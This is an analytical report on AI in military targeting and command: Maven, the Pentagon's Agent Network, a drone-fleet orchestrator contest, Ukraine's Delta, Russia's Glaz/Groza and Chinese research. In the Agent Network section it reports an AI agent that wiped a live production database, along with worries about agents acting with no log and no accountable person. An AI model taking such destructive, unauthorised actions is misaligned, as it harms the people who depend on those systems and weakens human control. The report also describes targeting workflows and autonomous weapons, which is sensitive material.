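### What the output figures measure

The best evidence of saved labour comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history, relied on more than 2,000 staff.

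That is a hundredfold difference, and some of it is probably real. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that before such software people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same analyst would have around thirty times as long for analysis. Joining the data, which is level 1 on the five-level scale of delegation, would be enough to produce that gain without any AI recommendations.

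However, the comparison is between an exercise and a war. In an exercise, no real enemy is trying to hide, and choosing the wrong target kills nobody. The two headcounts may also cover different work. A count of the 20 people in the room would leave out the people elsewhere who still have to train the vision models, maintain the no-strike lists and keep the data feeds running.

In the war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Central Command reported 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Klare reports that the White House later counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief,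 Cameron Stanley, crediting Maven with helping to strike them.

These totals work out at about 340 targets a day over the 38 days, roughly a third of the first day's number. The average is probably lower because the first day used up a list that staff had prepared in peacetime. The first-day figure of 1,000 is therefore a poor measure of how fast Maven can find new targets. It also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were in range, which software cannot quickly change.

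The comparisons with earlier wars are hard to reconcile. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, called the operation nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, when US forces had no Maven. Cooper may have been counting something other than targets, such as flights or bombs. But if his comparison is the better guide, Maven has mainly let far fewer people do the work, which would fit the exercise results.

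An anonymous NGA official in Manson's book made the largest claim, that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and language models add a fivefold increase. CSIS's comparison implies a limit of about 100 targets a day before Maven, which would become 5,000 if the two gains multiply. Nothing in the published record of the Iran war comes near that number, and one unnamed official's speed estimate is weak support for it.

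All these numbers measure speed and volume, not whether the targets were right. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many of Maven's proposals officers rejected, how many of the objects struck were correctly labelled, and how many civilians died. The White House maintained that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, while The New York Times and others reported the destruction of civilian facilities. CSIS believes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but its figures don't test this. Defense One, by contrast, argues from the strike on the school in Minab that targets moved through the process faster than people could validate them.

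### Agent Network

A person starts most of Maven's work by opening a feed, clicking on a box or typing a question. In Agent Network, which the Pentagon unveiled on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk, agents start the work. They continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", in the words of the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*.

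In the launcher example, one agent could detect overnight that a fuel truck has left its depot at an unusual hour. Another could find a radio intercept from the same valley, and a third could connect both to a radar detection that no analyst has opened. The officer on watch would then receive, without requesting it, a message that a launcher is probably preparing to fire, with three possible responses. MeriTalk reports that the agents will also support "predictive targeting", which presumably means estimating where a target will be before a sensor detects it.

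The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Two companies supply the main technology. Palantir provides the command software that underlies Maven. Lumbra, a newer firm led by military and intelligence veterans, provides the orchestration layer, which coordinates the agents.

The Pentagon says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision, which places it at level 3. But Davidovic's objection applies fully here. Agents that examine ten thousand vehicles and present five have eliminated nearly all the alternatives, even though they have not formally selected a target. The Pentagon's statement also describes only the authority it has given the agents, not what they could do with more.

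It is unclear how much of Agent Network is in service. At the launch, Stanley called it "warfighting AI at operational scale", but his own office, the CDAO, lists the project under "AI agent development and experimentation". The department promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation throughout, but by early December 2026 it appeared to have published no results from either. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, with existing programmes to continue unchanged, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reports that experts urged the office to tell the public as much as it had under its old name.

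Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports doubts about whether such agents are reliable. The most theoretical comes from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, the small unit of text it reads and writes, and Sikka argues that it must therefore make errors on tasks that require more computation. This argument is weaker against agents than against a model that answers in one go, because an agent can take more steps or pass a calculation to an ordinary program.

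A more practical worry is keeping control of AI agents. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about them, says agents have done weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he also cites a company whose agent wiped a live production database. He fears a confident agent with no log of its actions and no person responsible for it. A Pentagon intelligence-security official outside the programme described great enthusiasm for letting staff build their own agents, but said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

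If the official is right, the Pentagon is currently getting many agents without the common control loop that a single system in command would need. Lumbra's orchestration layer is the part of Agent Network that might become that control loop, but the department has not published how the layer works or how it handles conflicting outputs from two agents.

### Directing drones with plain-language orders

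Maven and Agent Network mostly find targets and propose what to do. On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon opened a contest for software that directs forces. Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offers up to $100 million for software that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into the actions of a whole fleet of drones, regardless of manufacturer.

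Lieutenant General Frank Donovan's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group runs the contest with the Defense Innovation Unit and the Navy. Donovan wants orders that express effects, constraints, timing and priorities. One might read, "Watch the strait until dawn, stay outside the twelve-mile line, and cover the northern channel first." The software would have to decide which boats and aircraft to send, where each should go, and what to do when one runs low on fuel. Donovan also requires that the human operator always understand what the system is doing and why. That gets harder as the fleet grows, since the software is meant to spare the operator most of the details.

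The companies compete in a series of increasingly difficult sprints, and any that fail one are eliminated. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* reports that SpaceX and its AI division xAI joined the contest, and that swarming remains largely unproven in combat. Earlier American trials were modest. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) describes one Navy programme in which about a dozen autonomous boats performed very simple manoeuvres, and another in which drones performed choreographed ones.

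TechRadar described a six-month competition. On 19 November, ten months after the launch, the department announced only that it had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results when the contest ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The department did not name a winner or say how many drones one person had managed to direct. The contest may well be producing good software, but so far the only public evidence is a specification.

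The Pentagon is building an organisation that could use such software. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command, a new four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts, should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, although it needs authorisation from Congress. Max Strasiser, the operating chief of the team setting it up, also manages the Pentagon's unmanned-systems programmes and speaks publicly for the orchestrator. The command will have a human commander, whom the Pentagon plans to nominate by 7 January.

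### NATO and Britain

NATO bought its own version, Maven Smart System NATO, in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters for the alliance's military operations. Each ally has its own rules about which intelligence the others may see, a problem that a single country can mostly avoid. The American Maven has a tool that automatically sends releasable material to partners and includes a library of disclosure policies that a language model can search. CSIS expects even partial automation to speed up sharing considerably. Stanley has said that the Pentagon is also working with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and "a few" NATO and Asian allies on what they need.

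Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027. In the Ministry of Defence's example, a sensor on a ship or in space identifies a threat, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation then disables it. The British Army tested a smaller network called Asgard in Estonia in 2025 to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. Both projects connect sensors to weapons across units that used to work separately, so they are closer to Maven than to an autonomous commander.

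### Where each system stands on the five levels

The placements below reflect both what each system is designed to do and the authority it has. They are judgments based on public descriptions, and classified settings could differ.

| System | State in December 2026 | Level | What would move it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | In use at all US combatant commands | 1 to 3: joins data, flags objects, ranks strike options | An order allowing strikes to proceed unless an officer objects |
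| Agent Network | Launched in June; no public results | 3, as announced | Agents that redirect sensors or task units without approval |
| Drone orchestrator | Contest unfinished | 5 for routes and tasks, if it meets its specification; unstated for weapons | Trials with many mixed drones under jamming, and a rule letting the software release weapons |
| Maven Smart System NATO | Acquired in 2025 | 1 to 3, as the same family of software | Agreement among member states to delegate strikes |
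| British targeting web | In development, due in 2027 | Up to 3, as described | A rule letting it assign weapons without approval |

Moving Maven from level 3 to level 4 would take little engineering. The detected target, the ranked weapons and the strike order are already on one screen, so a programmer could add a countdown after which the top option goes ahead. This is not permitted, and no published evidence shows that the top option is right often enough to justify it. But if officers almost never changed the first-ranked option, Maven would already be operating close to level 4 in practice, while remaining at level 3 on paper.

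Pentagon policy may leave more room for machines to select targets than official statements suggest. According to Defense One's account of Maven, the policy requires people to select all targets. But according to its article on the drone prize, a closer reading of the policy on autonomous weapons is that machines must be subordinate to human judgment, not necessarily to a human at each decision. Under that reading, a commander who set a swarm's aims and limits in advance might already have met the requirement.

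Maven's narrow scope is a bigger obstacle. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said his office is "really good" at tactical uses but not at understanding the whole data architecture, from the front through logistics to procurement. After 13,000 strikes in 38 days, he asked whether supply chains could support that pace for months or years. The Pentagon is now adding simulations and data on munitions stocks, unit readiness and supply to Maven. Until it has them, the software can rank the weapons that could hit a launcher today, but it has little basis for deciding whether to save a missile for a more important target next month.

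## What Ukraine, Russia and China have built

The Pentagon is still running a contest for software that can direct a mixed fleet of drones. Ukraine already uses one shared system to send thousands of drones after targets, although duty officers decide which units get which targets. Russia spent two decades on a more ambitious design, but its troops ended up relying on smaller tools, many of which civilian engineers and volunteers built during the war. Chinese military writers have the most ambitious ideas of the three, but there is the least public evidence that those ideas work in the field.

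### How Delta finds a target and passes it on

Delta is the battle-management software that Ukraine's forces use to follow a battle and coordinate their units. It came from Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers who were experimenting with reconnaissance drones in 2014. Targets had often gone by the time a chain of radio calls reached the artillery, so the group made a digital map on which everyone could mark what they saw. Méheut and Konovalova (2026) report in *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon* that the army largely resisted the map for years, until Russia's invasion of 2022. In August 2025 the defence minister signed a decree introducing Delta at all levels of the armed forces and said it would become "the only source for all data exchange", according to Janes.

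The map now combines drone video, satellite images, radio intercepts, fixed cameras and reports from troops. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* compares Delta with CJADC2, the US aim of linking sensors and weapons across all services and allies. In late 2024, troops were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects to the map each month. Each object is listed with its type, an image and the name of its source, so an officer who doubts an entry can contact the person who reported it. This partly addresses Davidovic's worry about software that selects the evidence, at least while people still add the objects.

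Méheut and Konovalova watched Delta in use at an underground command post on the eastern front. Drone video played on dozens of screens, with coloured frames around whatever the software had detected. Green meant Russian equipment, blue meant Ukrainian forces, and orange meant that the two were hard to tell apart. A red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged the soldier's coordinates, which put a diamond on the map shared by every unit in the area. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, and the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams in two other units so that they could try.

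In this case the software detected the soldier and carried the messages, while the officer decided to act and whom to ask for help. Delta works much like the screen in an ambulance dispatch room, which shows everyone the call while a person decides which crew to send.

Two modules handle most of the tasking. Target Hub lets users assign targets and exchange them on the map, according to UNITED24 Media, and helps neighbouring units avoid unnecessary repeat strikes (RFE/RL, 2026). In Mission Control, which looks like a spreadsheet, drone operators enter the time, place and type of each flight so that units don't jam one another's drones or compete for the same radio frequencies. In late 2024, they were planning about 106,000 missions a month this way.

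A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that the first artillery round used to be fired at least 20 minutes after a report of an enemy position, and is now fired within three to five. This is one officer's estimate, but it is plausible. Most of the time saved probably comes from cutting out radio calls, which a shared map (level 1) could do without AI.

The Ukrainian defence ministry reports that Delta records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit a day. At that rate, Ukraine hits more targets in two days than the White House counted in the first 38 days of the war in Iran. But a target in Ukraine may be one running soldier, while many of those in Iran were command posts and air-defence sites, so the totals can't be used to judge whether Ukraine or the United States has better software.

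### Where the 2.2-second figure comes from

Delta's automatic detection comes from a program called Avengers, which searches video from drones and fixed cameras for enemy forces. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, Avengers could identify 70 percent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single unit in 2.2 seconds. Both figures come from *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, the ministry's account of what it showed at the London Defence Conference in 2025. The 2.2-second figure is widely repeated, and UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, from October 2026, traces it to the ministry.

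The ministry gave no test conditions, such as the weather, distance, video quality or computer used, and did not say when timing started. Another Ukrainian government site, Digital State, words the claim as "in as little as 2.2 seconds", which would make it a best case rather than an average.

Detection by Avengers takes about two seconds of a kill chain that lasts three to five minutes, so speeding it up would barely change when the artillery fires.

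The 70 percent figure is more useful because it implies that the program misses three targets in ten. But the ministry does not give a false alarm rate, and without one the figure means little, because a program could find every tank by marking every object in view as a target.

In August 2026 the ministry repeated the 70 percent figure in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, this time for "all enemy targets". By then the training data consisted of 5 million labelled frames, and included infantry and drones as well as vehicles and artillery. Soldiers on foot are harder to spot than tanks, so Avengers may have improved a good deal even though the figure stayed the same. Or the ministry may have reused an old number.

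Avengers is probably most valuable for the amount of video it can process, more than 100,000 drone streams a month. It would take an enormous staff to view them all with the same attention. This capacity also gives Avengers some influence over target selection, although it has no authority to select targets. If an officer has thirty feeds to follow and looks mainly at the ones with frames on them, a vehicle that the program missed may get no attention.

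### Planning tools on trial

Delta's users mostly deal with one target at a time. Ukraine is now testing software for deciding what a brigade or corps should do next.

SPECTR comes from A1, Tsvok's AI centre at the defence ministry. Méheut and Konovalova describe it as essentially a chatbot that connects to Delta and other software and answers commanders' questions. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces* lists its tasks as processing battlefield data, finding patterns, recommending options for operational planning and automating routine headquarters work. Tsvok also wants it to help commanders anticipate what Russian forces will do. As of late September 2026, several combat units were testing SPECTR, and A1 was still developing it.

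SPECTR both automates paperwork and predicts manoeuvres, and the predictions are harder to check. An officer can check a draft report against the facts in a few minutes, but has to wait until Thursday to check a prediction that a Russian regiment will attack from the north that day. Even then, a wrong prediction may have been reasonable, because the regiment may have changed its plan after seeing Ukrainian troops move. A1 has published no record of how often SPECTR's predictions come true.

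Marichka is at an earlier stage. The Central Research Institute of the Armed Forces, which is separate from A1, presented it on 22 July 2026. The institute's head, Colonel Yurii Kliat, said that commanders at brigade level and above need six to twelve hours to decide on a combat action, and that Marichka could resolve the same questions in minutes. According to TechRadar's *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack*, in that time it would gather and verify information, calculate the balance of forces, estimate the resources needed and the likely losses, and show the commander several modelled options on an interactive map.

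So far this is an aim. hromadske's *Ukrainian military unveils its own AI system, Marichka* (2026) reports that the institute built the prototype from open-source information and is testing it on training data, without classified material. A real brigade plan depends on classified information, such as which of the brigade's battalions is short of shells. The institute has not disclosed whether Marichka will connect to Delta. Ukraine's military ordered an earlier headquarters system, Dzvin, in 2016 and froze it in 2021 after disputes over cost, deadlines and ownership.

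The promised time saving may also come partly from faster paperwork rather than tactical decisions. The six to twelve hours a Ukrainian commander spends planning include work on roughly 20 documents. If software drafted those, planning could get much faster without the software making any judgment about where to attack.

Two smaller tools have narrower aims. A Ukrainian-NATO model uses past data and weather to forecast the types, areas and time windows of Russian drone attacks on the front line. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks*, reports that its developers have tested it on real data and that it is ready to connect to the army's systems. Its forecasts are much easier to score than predictions of a regiment's manoeuvres, because drones attack every day and each day gives a clear result. The other tool, which ranks artillery plans, is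 in trials.

By early 2024, the Ukrainian military had also begun using Palantir's software to analyse intelligence and plan operations, according to a Time report cited in The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Ukraine therefore has at least three possible sources of planning advice (SPECTR, Marichka and Palantir), but no public plan for handling conflicting advice.

A1 also has not settled how to tell whether AI is helping. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), Tsvok named faster kill chains and more accurate strikes as the signs of success, but said his centre was still working out with combat units how to measure them across the whole process.

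### Drones that steer themselves

SPECTR and Marichka advise people but do not fire weapons. Ukraine's self-guiding drones act on their own but have almost no information about the wider battle.

The most common kind of AI-guided drone uses what Ukrainians call last-mile guidance. A pilot flies the drone towards a vehicle and locks onto it, then image-recognition software steers for the final stretch. This is useful because jamming often cuts the radio link just before impact. The pilot still chooses the target and decides to attack it.

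The defence ministry also lists, among the most common uses for models trained on its data, drones that enter an assigned area, detect a target by themselves and act "in accordance with the mission logic". If that logic permits a strike without human approval, the drone is choosing its own target, which is level 5 within a very small scope. The ministry does not publish how many drones work this way or how often they strike without a pilot's approval.

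Tsvok would accept full autonomy if, for example, the enemy were advancing from a known direction and commanders were absolutely certain that no friendly forces were in the area. An automatic gun turret could then fire on any object it recognises. He says the risks are harder to manage where civilians may be present.

His turret example depends on a judgment somebody has already made about one strip of ground. The turret can work without information about why the strip matters or what will happen if the enemy goes around it. For command to be automated, SPECTR or a similar system would have to decide where the turrets go, and the army would have to let it.

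### Russia's large design and its smaller tools

Russia set out to build something close to a single system long before Ukraine did. In the early 2000s its defence ministry began work on an automated command and control system meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons, from the general staff down to tactical units. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* traces what happened to it, using Russian military journals and more than 150 Telegram channels.

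The ministry wrote standards for terms, data and hardware, and in 2013 adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, to run everything. But it never got a complete system working at the tactical level. CSIS blames organisation more than technology. The state institutes that design the software are good at missiles but poor at modern software, and they still gather user requirements partly through paper questionnaires. An earlier tactical system reached production by 2018, but troops reported unreliable data links and weak resistance to jamming.

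Its apparent successor, Svod, is meant to give tactical units a shared picture of the battle. The defence minister announced it in August 2025, with field trials due that autumn. CSIS could not determine whether Svod is a new design or reworks older projects.

Russian troops use Glaz/Groza, software whose developers are unknown. It had spread widely among drone and artillery units by August 2025. The drone operator places a crosshair on a target and clicks once. Glaz, which runs on the drone's controller, extracts the coordinates and sends them to a tablet running Groza. Groza calculates the range, direction and elevation from stored firing tables, and an officer sends these to the guns. When the first round lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. CSIS reports that this has cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes.

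The resulting time is close to the three to five minutes that the Ukrainian battalion officer described. Hardly any of the time saved depends on AI; firing tables, for example, are older than computers. Glaz/Groza speeds up a strike after a person has chosen the target, and it covers only a drone crew and the guns that crew works with.

CSIS relies on Russian assessments of the country's AI, which use technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 (basic research) to 9 (proven in use). Russian specialists rate Russia's image and signal recognition at 6 to 9, but its text processing at only 1 to 3. Text processing matters because orders, reports and plans are text, and Russian commanders spend more than 55 percent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents.

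The low score may soon be out of date, if it isn't already. It reflects what Russia's military had available, when no language tool was certified for secure military use. But Russian developers already adapt foreign open-weight models, such as Qwen and LLaMA, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. CSIS expects the military to draw on these, perhaps through civilian engineers working informally. Russia could therefore get a capable planning assistant without building one from scratch, though it would still have to connect it to good data.

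The ministry has been most active on data. In 2025 it began building a database of drone video and strike results, with each recording linked to the pilot's personal number. This makes it harder for units to exaggerate their successes and provides labelled material for training AI. Even so, Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that their drone-management software was 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine's.

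There is little public evidence that Russia uses AI to plan drone and missile attacks. The best-documented planning tool is a newer part of Groza that lets units reserve radio frequencies and plan drone routes that keep a radio link, which is ordinary route planning for flights near the front. Russian military writing describes a future AI component that would forecast losses and the speed of an advance, then draft courses of action for both sides and leave the decision to the commander. CSIS documents this as a concept and identifies no working system that picks the targets or routes for Russia's long-range raids on Ukrainian cities. Such a system may exist in secret, but the size and timing of the raids do not prove it, since human staffs can also plan large raids.

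### China's "intelligentized warfare"

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe their modernisation in three overlapping parts. Mechanisation means tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatisation means connecting them through networks. "Intelligentisation" means using AI throughout, including in commanders' decisions. China's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

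The Pentagon's 2024 report to Congress on the Chinese military describes a related idea called multi-domain precision warfare. The PLA would use a command network with AI and large amounts of data to find weak points across the US operational system, then combine forces from different services to strike them. Besides finding individual targets, such as a launcher hidden under trees, a program would work out whether losing a fuel depot, a satellite link or a headquarters would do the most to stop an American campaign.

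The technology the PLA has demonstrably fielded is more ordinary. The Pentagon describes an Integrated Command Platform that the PLA has been extending to lower-level units so that its services can communicate in joint operations. Based on that description, the platform is at level 1.

Procurement records show what the PLA wants beyond this. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. Autonomous vehicles and intelligence analysis were prominent among them, while command and control accounted for only a small share. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, and found that the PLA was seeking AI for faster decisions, data fusion and targeting. This suggests growing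 interest in command, although the first study counted contracts and the second examined requests. Both kinds of record show what PLA offices wanted or agreed to buy, but not whether any unit received software that worked.

The most striking Chinese results come from laboratories. In 2017 CASIA-Prophet, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, beat human teams 7 to 1 in a national wargaming contest. In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported on a virtual commander at the PLA National Defence University's Joint Operations College. It replaces the top human commander in large computer war games, because senior officers are rarely free to play the same game hundreds of times. Its designers limited its memory so that it forgets as a person would.

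Within the game, this program does the job an AI commander would do in a real theatre of war. But it commands simulated units that receive every order and report their positions accurately. The newspaper also noted that the Communist Party's rule, "the Party commands the gun", keeps such a program out of real command. Like NATO's definition of command, that rule would apply however well the software performed.

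Reuters reported in 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They estimated that human planners would need 48 hours, or about 17 seconds per scenario. That is barely enough time to read a map, so the researchers can't have been measuring planning as a brigade staff would understand it.

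Chinese experts often write openly about the obstacles. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by CSET's Sam Bresnick, reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles by military and defence-industry experts. The experts worried about poor data, inadequate sensors, vulnerable networks, weak testing and AI that commanders could not trust, and many believed that China was behind the United States. The articles predate today's AI agents, so their doubts about what models can do are dated. Their doubts about data remain more relevant, because China has not fought a major war since 1979 and has nothing like Ukraine's 5 million frames from combat.

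The PLA also worries about its officers. For years, its own publications have used the phrase "five incapables" to criticize some commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Leaders who believe this have an unusually strong reason to want software that commands well, but the same officers would have to notice when the software was wrong.

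### How the three countries compare

The levels below are judgments from public evidence, and secret systems could change them.

| Country | Level and scope in use | Level and scope on trial or in the laboratory | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Delta: 1 to 2, along the whole front. Some drones: up to 5, within one assigned area | SPECTR (combat units) and Marichka (training data only): 3, for headquarters planning | Strong that troops rely on Delta; weak on detection accuracy; developers' accounts only for SPECTR and Marichka |
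| Russia | Glaz/Groza: 1, with automatic fire calculations, for drone crews and artillery | Svod: 1, for tactical units. AI forecasts for commanders: 3, as a concept | Fair for Glaz/Groza; weak for Svod and for AI planning of long-range attacks |
| China | Integrated Command Platform: 1, across the services | Virtual commander: 5, across all forces in a computer war game | Good for doctrine and tenders; weak for working AI in PLA headquarters |

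## Can all battlefield data be joined in one system?

Ukraine's Delta system combines one army's reports about one front on a single map. The United States wants to do the same for all its services, eleven combatant commands, the intelligence agencies and its allies, most of which built their systems separately. An AI system directing a whole theatre of war would need this combined data, because it could not choose between defending a port and hunting a launcher if it had reports about only one of them.

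### From two reports to one truck

Suppose a ground radar and a drone's camera both detect a truck on a desert road. The radar measures the truck's distance, direction and speed, while the camera records video from which software estimates its position and speed.

The two reports need the same format, units and names, so that "truck" in one feed and "heavy wheeled vehicle" in the other fall into one category. People have to do this matching when no program can. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes "swivel chair" analysis, in which staff copy data by hand from several screens into another system. This happens partly because some contractors' software has proprietary connections that limit what the government can attach to it.

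The reports also need a common clock and a common map grid. A truck travelling at 45 miles per hour covers about 20 metres a second, so a camera report that arrives ten seconds late without an accurate time stamp puts the truck about 200 metres from its true position. A one-degree error in the recorded direction of the drone's camera shifts the mapped position of a truck five kilometres away by almost 90 metres.

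The software then has to determine whether the readings come from one truck or two. In Davidovic's example, the radar reads 45 miles per hour and the camera 38. The usual method compares the gap between two readings with the error engineers expect from the sensors. Suppose the radar is typically off by 2 miles per hour and the camera by 5 (figures chosen for illustration). The expected error in the difference is √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4. The actual gap of 7 is about 1.3 times that, so a rule that accepts gaps up to 3 times the expected error would treat the readings as one truck. A real system would also test position and direction this way.

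If the readings match, the software combines them, giving more weight to the more accurate sensor:

speed = (45/2² + 38/5²) ÷ (1/2² + 1/5²) ≈ 44 miles per hour

The expected error falls to about 1.9, slightly lower than with the radar alone. But this calculation holds only if the sensors' errors are independent. An analyst might watch the drone video and file a written report, which an allied headquarters then repeats. If the system counts these as three separate sightings of a truck, the map will show far more confidence than one sighting justifies.

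An officer also needs the right to see the result. The US marking NOFORN bars all foreigners from an item, and GAO found that officials have difficulty changing such markings, even when they are too strict. Officials also told GAO that the United States can't put Australia and Japan on one network unless those two countries have agreed to share data with each other, even if it shares data with both. Joining data can restrict access further. If a secret radio intercept helped locate the truck, the combined position may also be secret, and an ally who could have seen the radar report alone may see nothing.

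A joined system also depends on radio links. If a link is jammed, the map can look normal with half the reports missing, and an area with no reports looks much like one with no enemy in it.

### How a fixed rule and an AI agent would each settle the truck's speed

The rule above is easy to inspect. If the error figures are right, an engineer can calculate in advance how often it will mistake one truck for two. With the camera's error set at 1 mile per hour instead of 5, the same gap would be 3.1 times the expected error, and the map would show two trucks. A looser rule could merge two vehicles into one, for example when the radar is following the first truck in a convoy and the camera is following the second. Showing an extra truck wastes a drone flight, but a merger could leave a civilian vehicle next to the target off the map.

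Davidovic suspects that older fusion software is often cruder still, displaying the most confident sensor's reading, perhaps with a count of how many other sensors agree.

In the agent design she describes, a language model writes a short description of the situation, such as "we are now tracking trucks in an off-grid area", and passes it to a smaller component that reconciles the readings. That component accounts for the camera's angle and reporting delay, and concludes that both sensors probably measured the same truck. If the match remains uncertain, the agent can send another drone to look. The agent can also use a record of which sensors have worked well in similar terrain.

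This saves a lot of programming. The 179 sources that fed Central Command's map in 2024 make almost 16,000 possible pairs. Many pairs could share a rule, but nobody would want to write and maintain rules for the rest.

However, the agent's explanation is weaker evidence than it sounds. A late report and an awkward camera angle could make one truck appear to have two speeds, but they are just as likely when there are two trucks. If the description mentions a search for "the truck", it may also bias every later component towards finding one. Engineers have no stated threshold from which to calculate the error rate, so testers would have to measure it in battlefield-like conditions.

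Using both the formula and the agent looks better than using either alone. The formula would match the clear cases, and the agent would handle those near the threshold, mainly by getting another observation. Neither can produce an accurate picture from decoys or out-of-date records.

### Six years of trying to connect the US military

Since 2019, the US has aimed to link sensors and weapons across all services and allies, an effort now called CJADC2. Its original slogan was "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see this as unrealistic and unhelpful.

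GAO found in an April 2025 audit that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding spending on CJADC2 or measuring progress towards it. GAO listed eight combatant commands with their own large data-sharing projects, and officials at several commands could not explain how their work contributed to the common aim. GAO recommended that the Pentagon create such a framework, share the lessons of experiments, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon partly agreed with the first recommendation and agreed with the other two.

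The audit also found successes. Central Command said that data-sharing methods from one experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. Another experiment joined operations data to logistics data, so planners could immediately see supply problems in a proposed plan instead of comparing documents and slides. The second result matters more for an AI commander, because a system needs logistics data to direct a campaign but can rank targets without it.

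Officials at the Pentagon's AI office told GAO that there would be no single data repository or integration layer across the department. They planned to connect data where it is already stored.

A later audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (July 2025), found that the Pentagon was making progress but still shared secrets with allies through separate networks. The Pentagon wanted to move to data-centric security, in which each item carries its own access rules, instead of relying on a guarded network. That requires everyone to label data in the same way, and the Pentagon had no standard for labels on the networks it shares with allies. The inspectors concluded that the technology was advancing faster than the policy. During the audit, however, the Pentagon approved a common method for assessing the risks of such networks.

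The Pentagon has continued to fund CJADC2. According to CSIS, its 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion to deliver the concept through Maven, the current hub, and a companion system called the Joint Fires Network. CSIS still considers the full concept unrealised and thinks Maven's role will depend on whether the Pentagon can fix the internal problems that GAO described.

Human theatre commanders have always fought with partial data, so an AI commander wouldn't need every report to match them. The legal and commercial barriers limit how good it could be but don't rule it out. The harder problem is that a commander, human or machine, often can't tell whether a missing report would have changed the decision. An experienced officer may know that the navy usually has information about a particular strait and call to ask. Software would need a record of which sources are missing and a way to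 request their data.

### The Army's attempt, from first trial to division scale

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's attempt to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics, airspace and other functions. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes NGC2's four layers. The transport layer consists of radios and satellite links, and the infrastructure layer consists of computers and cloud storage. The data layer provides a common source of information, and the application layer contains the tools soldiers use.

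The Army requested $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal 2026, with 89 percent for transport and infrastructure and about 4 percent, or $140 million, for the data layer. Much of the hardware money was for replacing old equipment, which the Army might have done anyway, but the proportions still suggest that carrying data to soldiers costs far more than merging it.

*‘It’s about lethal formations’* (Heininger, 2025) reports that the Army tried out the idea in March 2025 and held its first live-fire trial that September with the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. Anduril, which led the development team, said that soldiers using the new software fired 26 howitzer missions, each in seconds, while crews using the older system struggled with delays.

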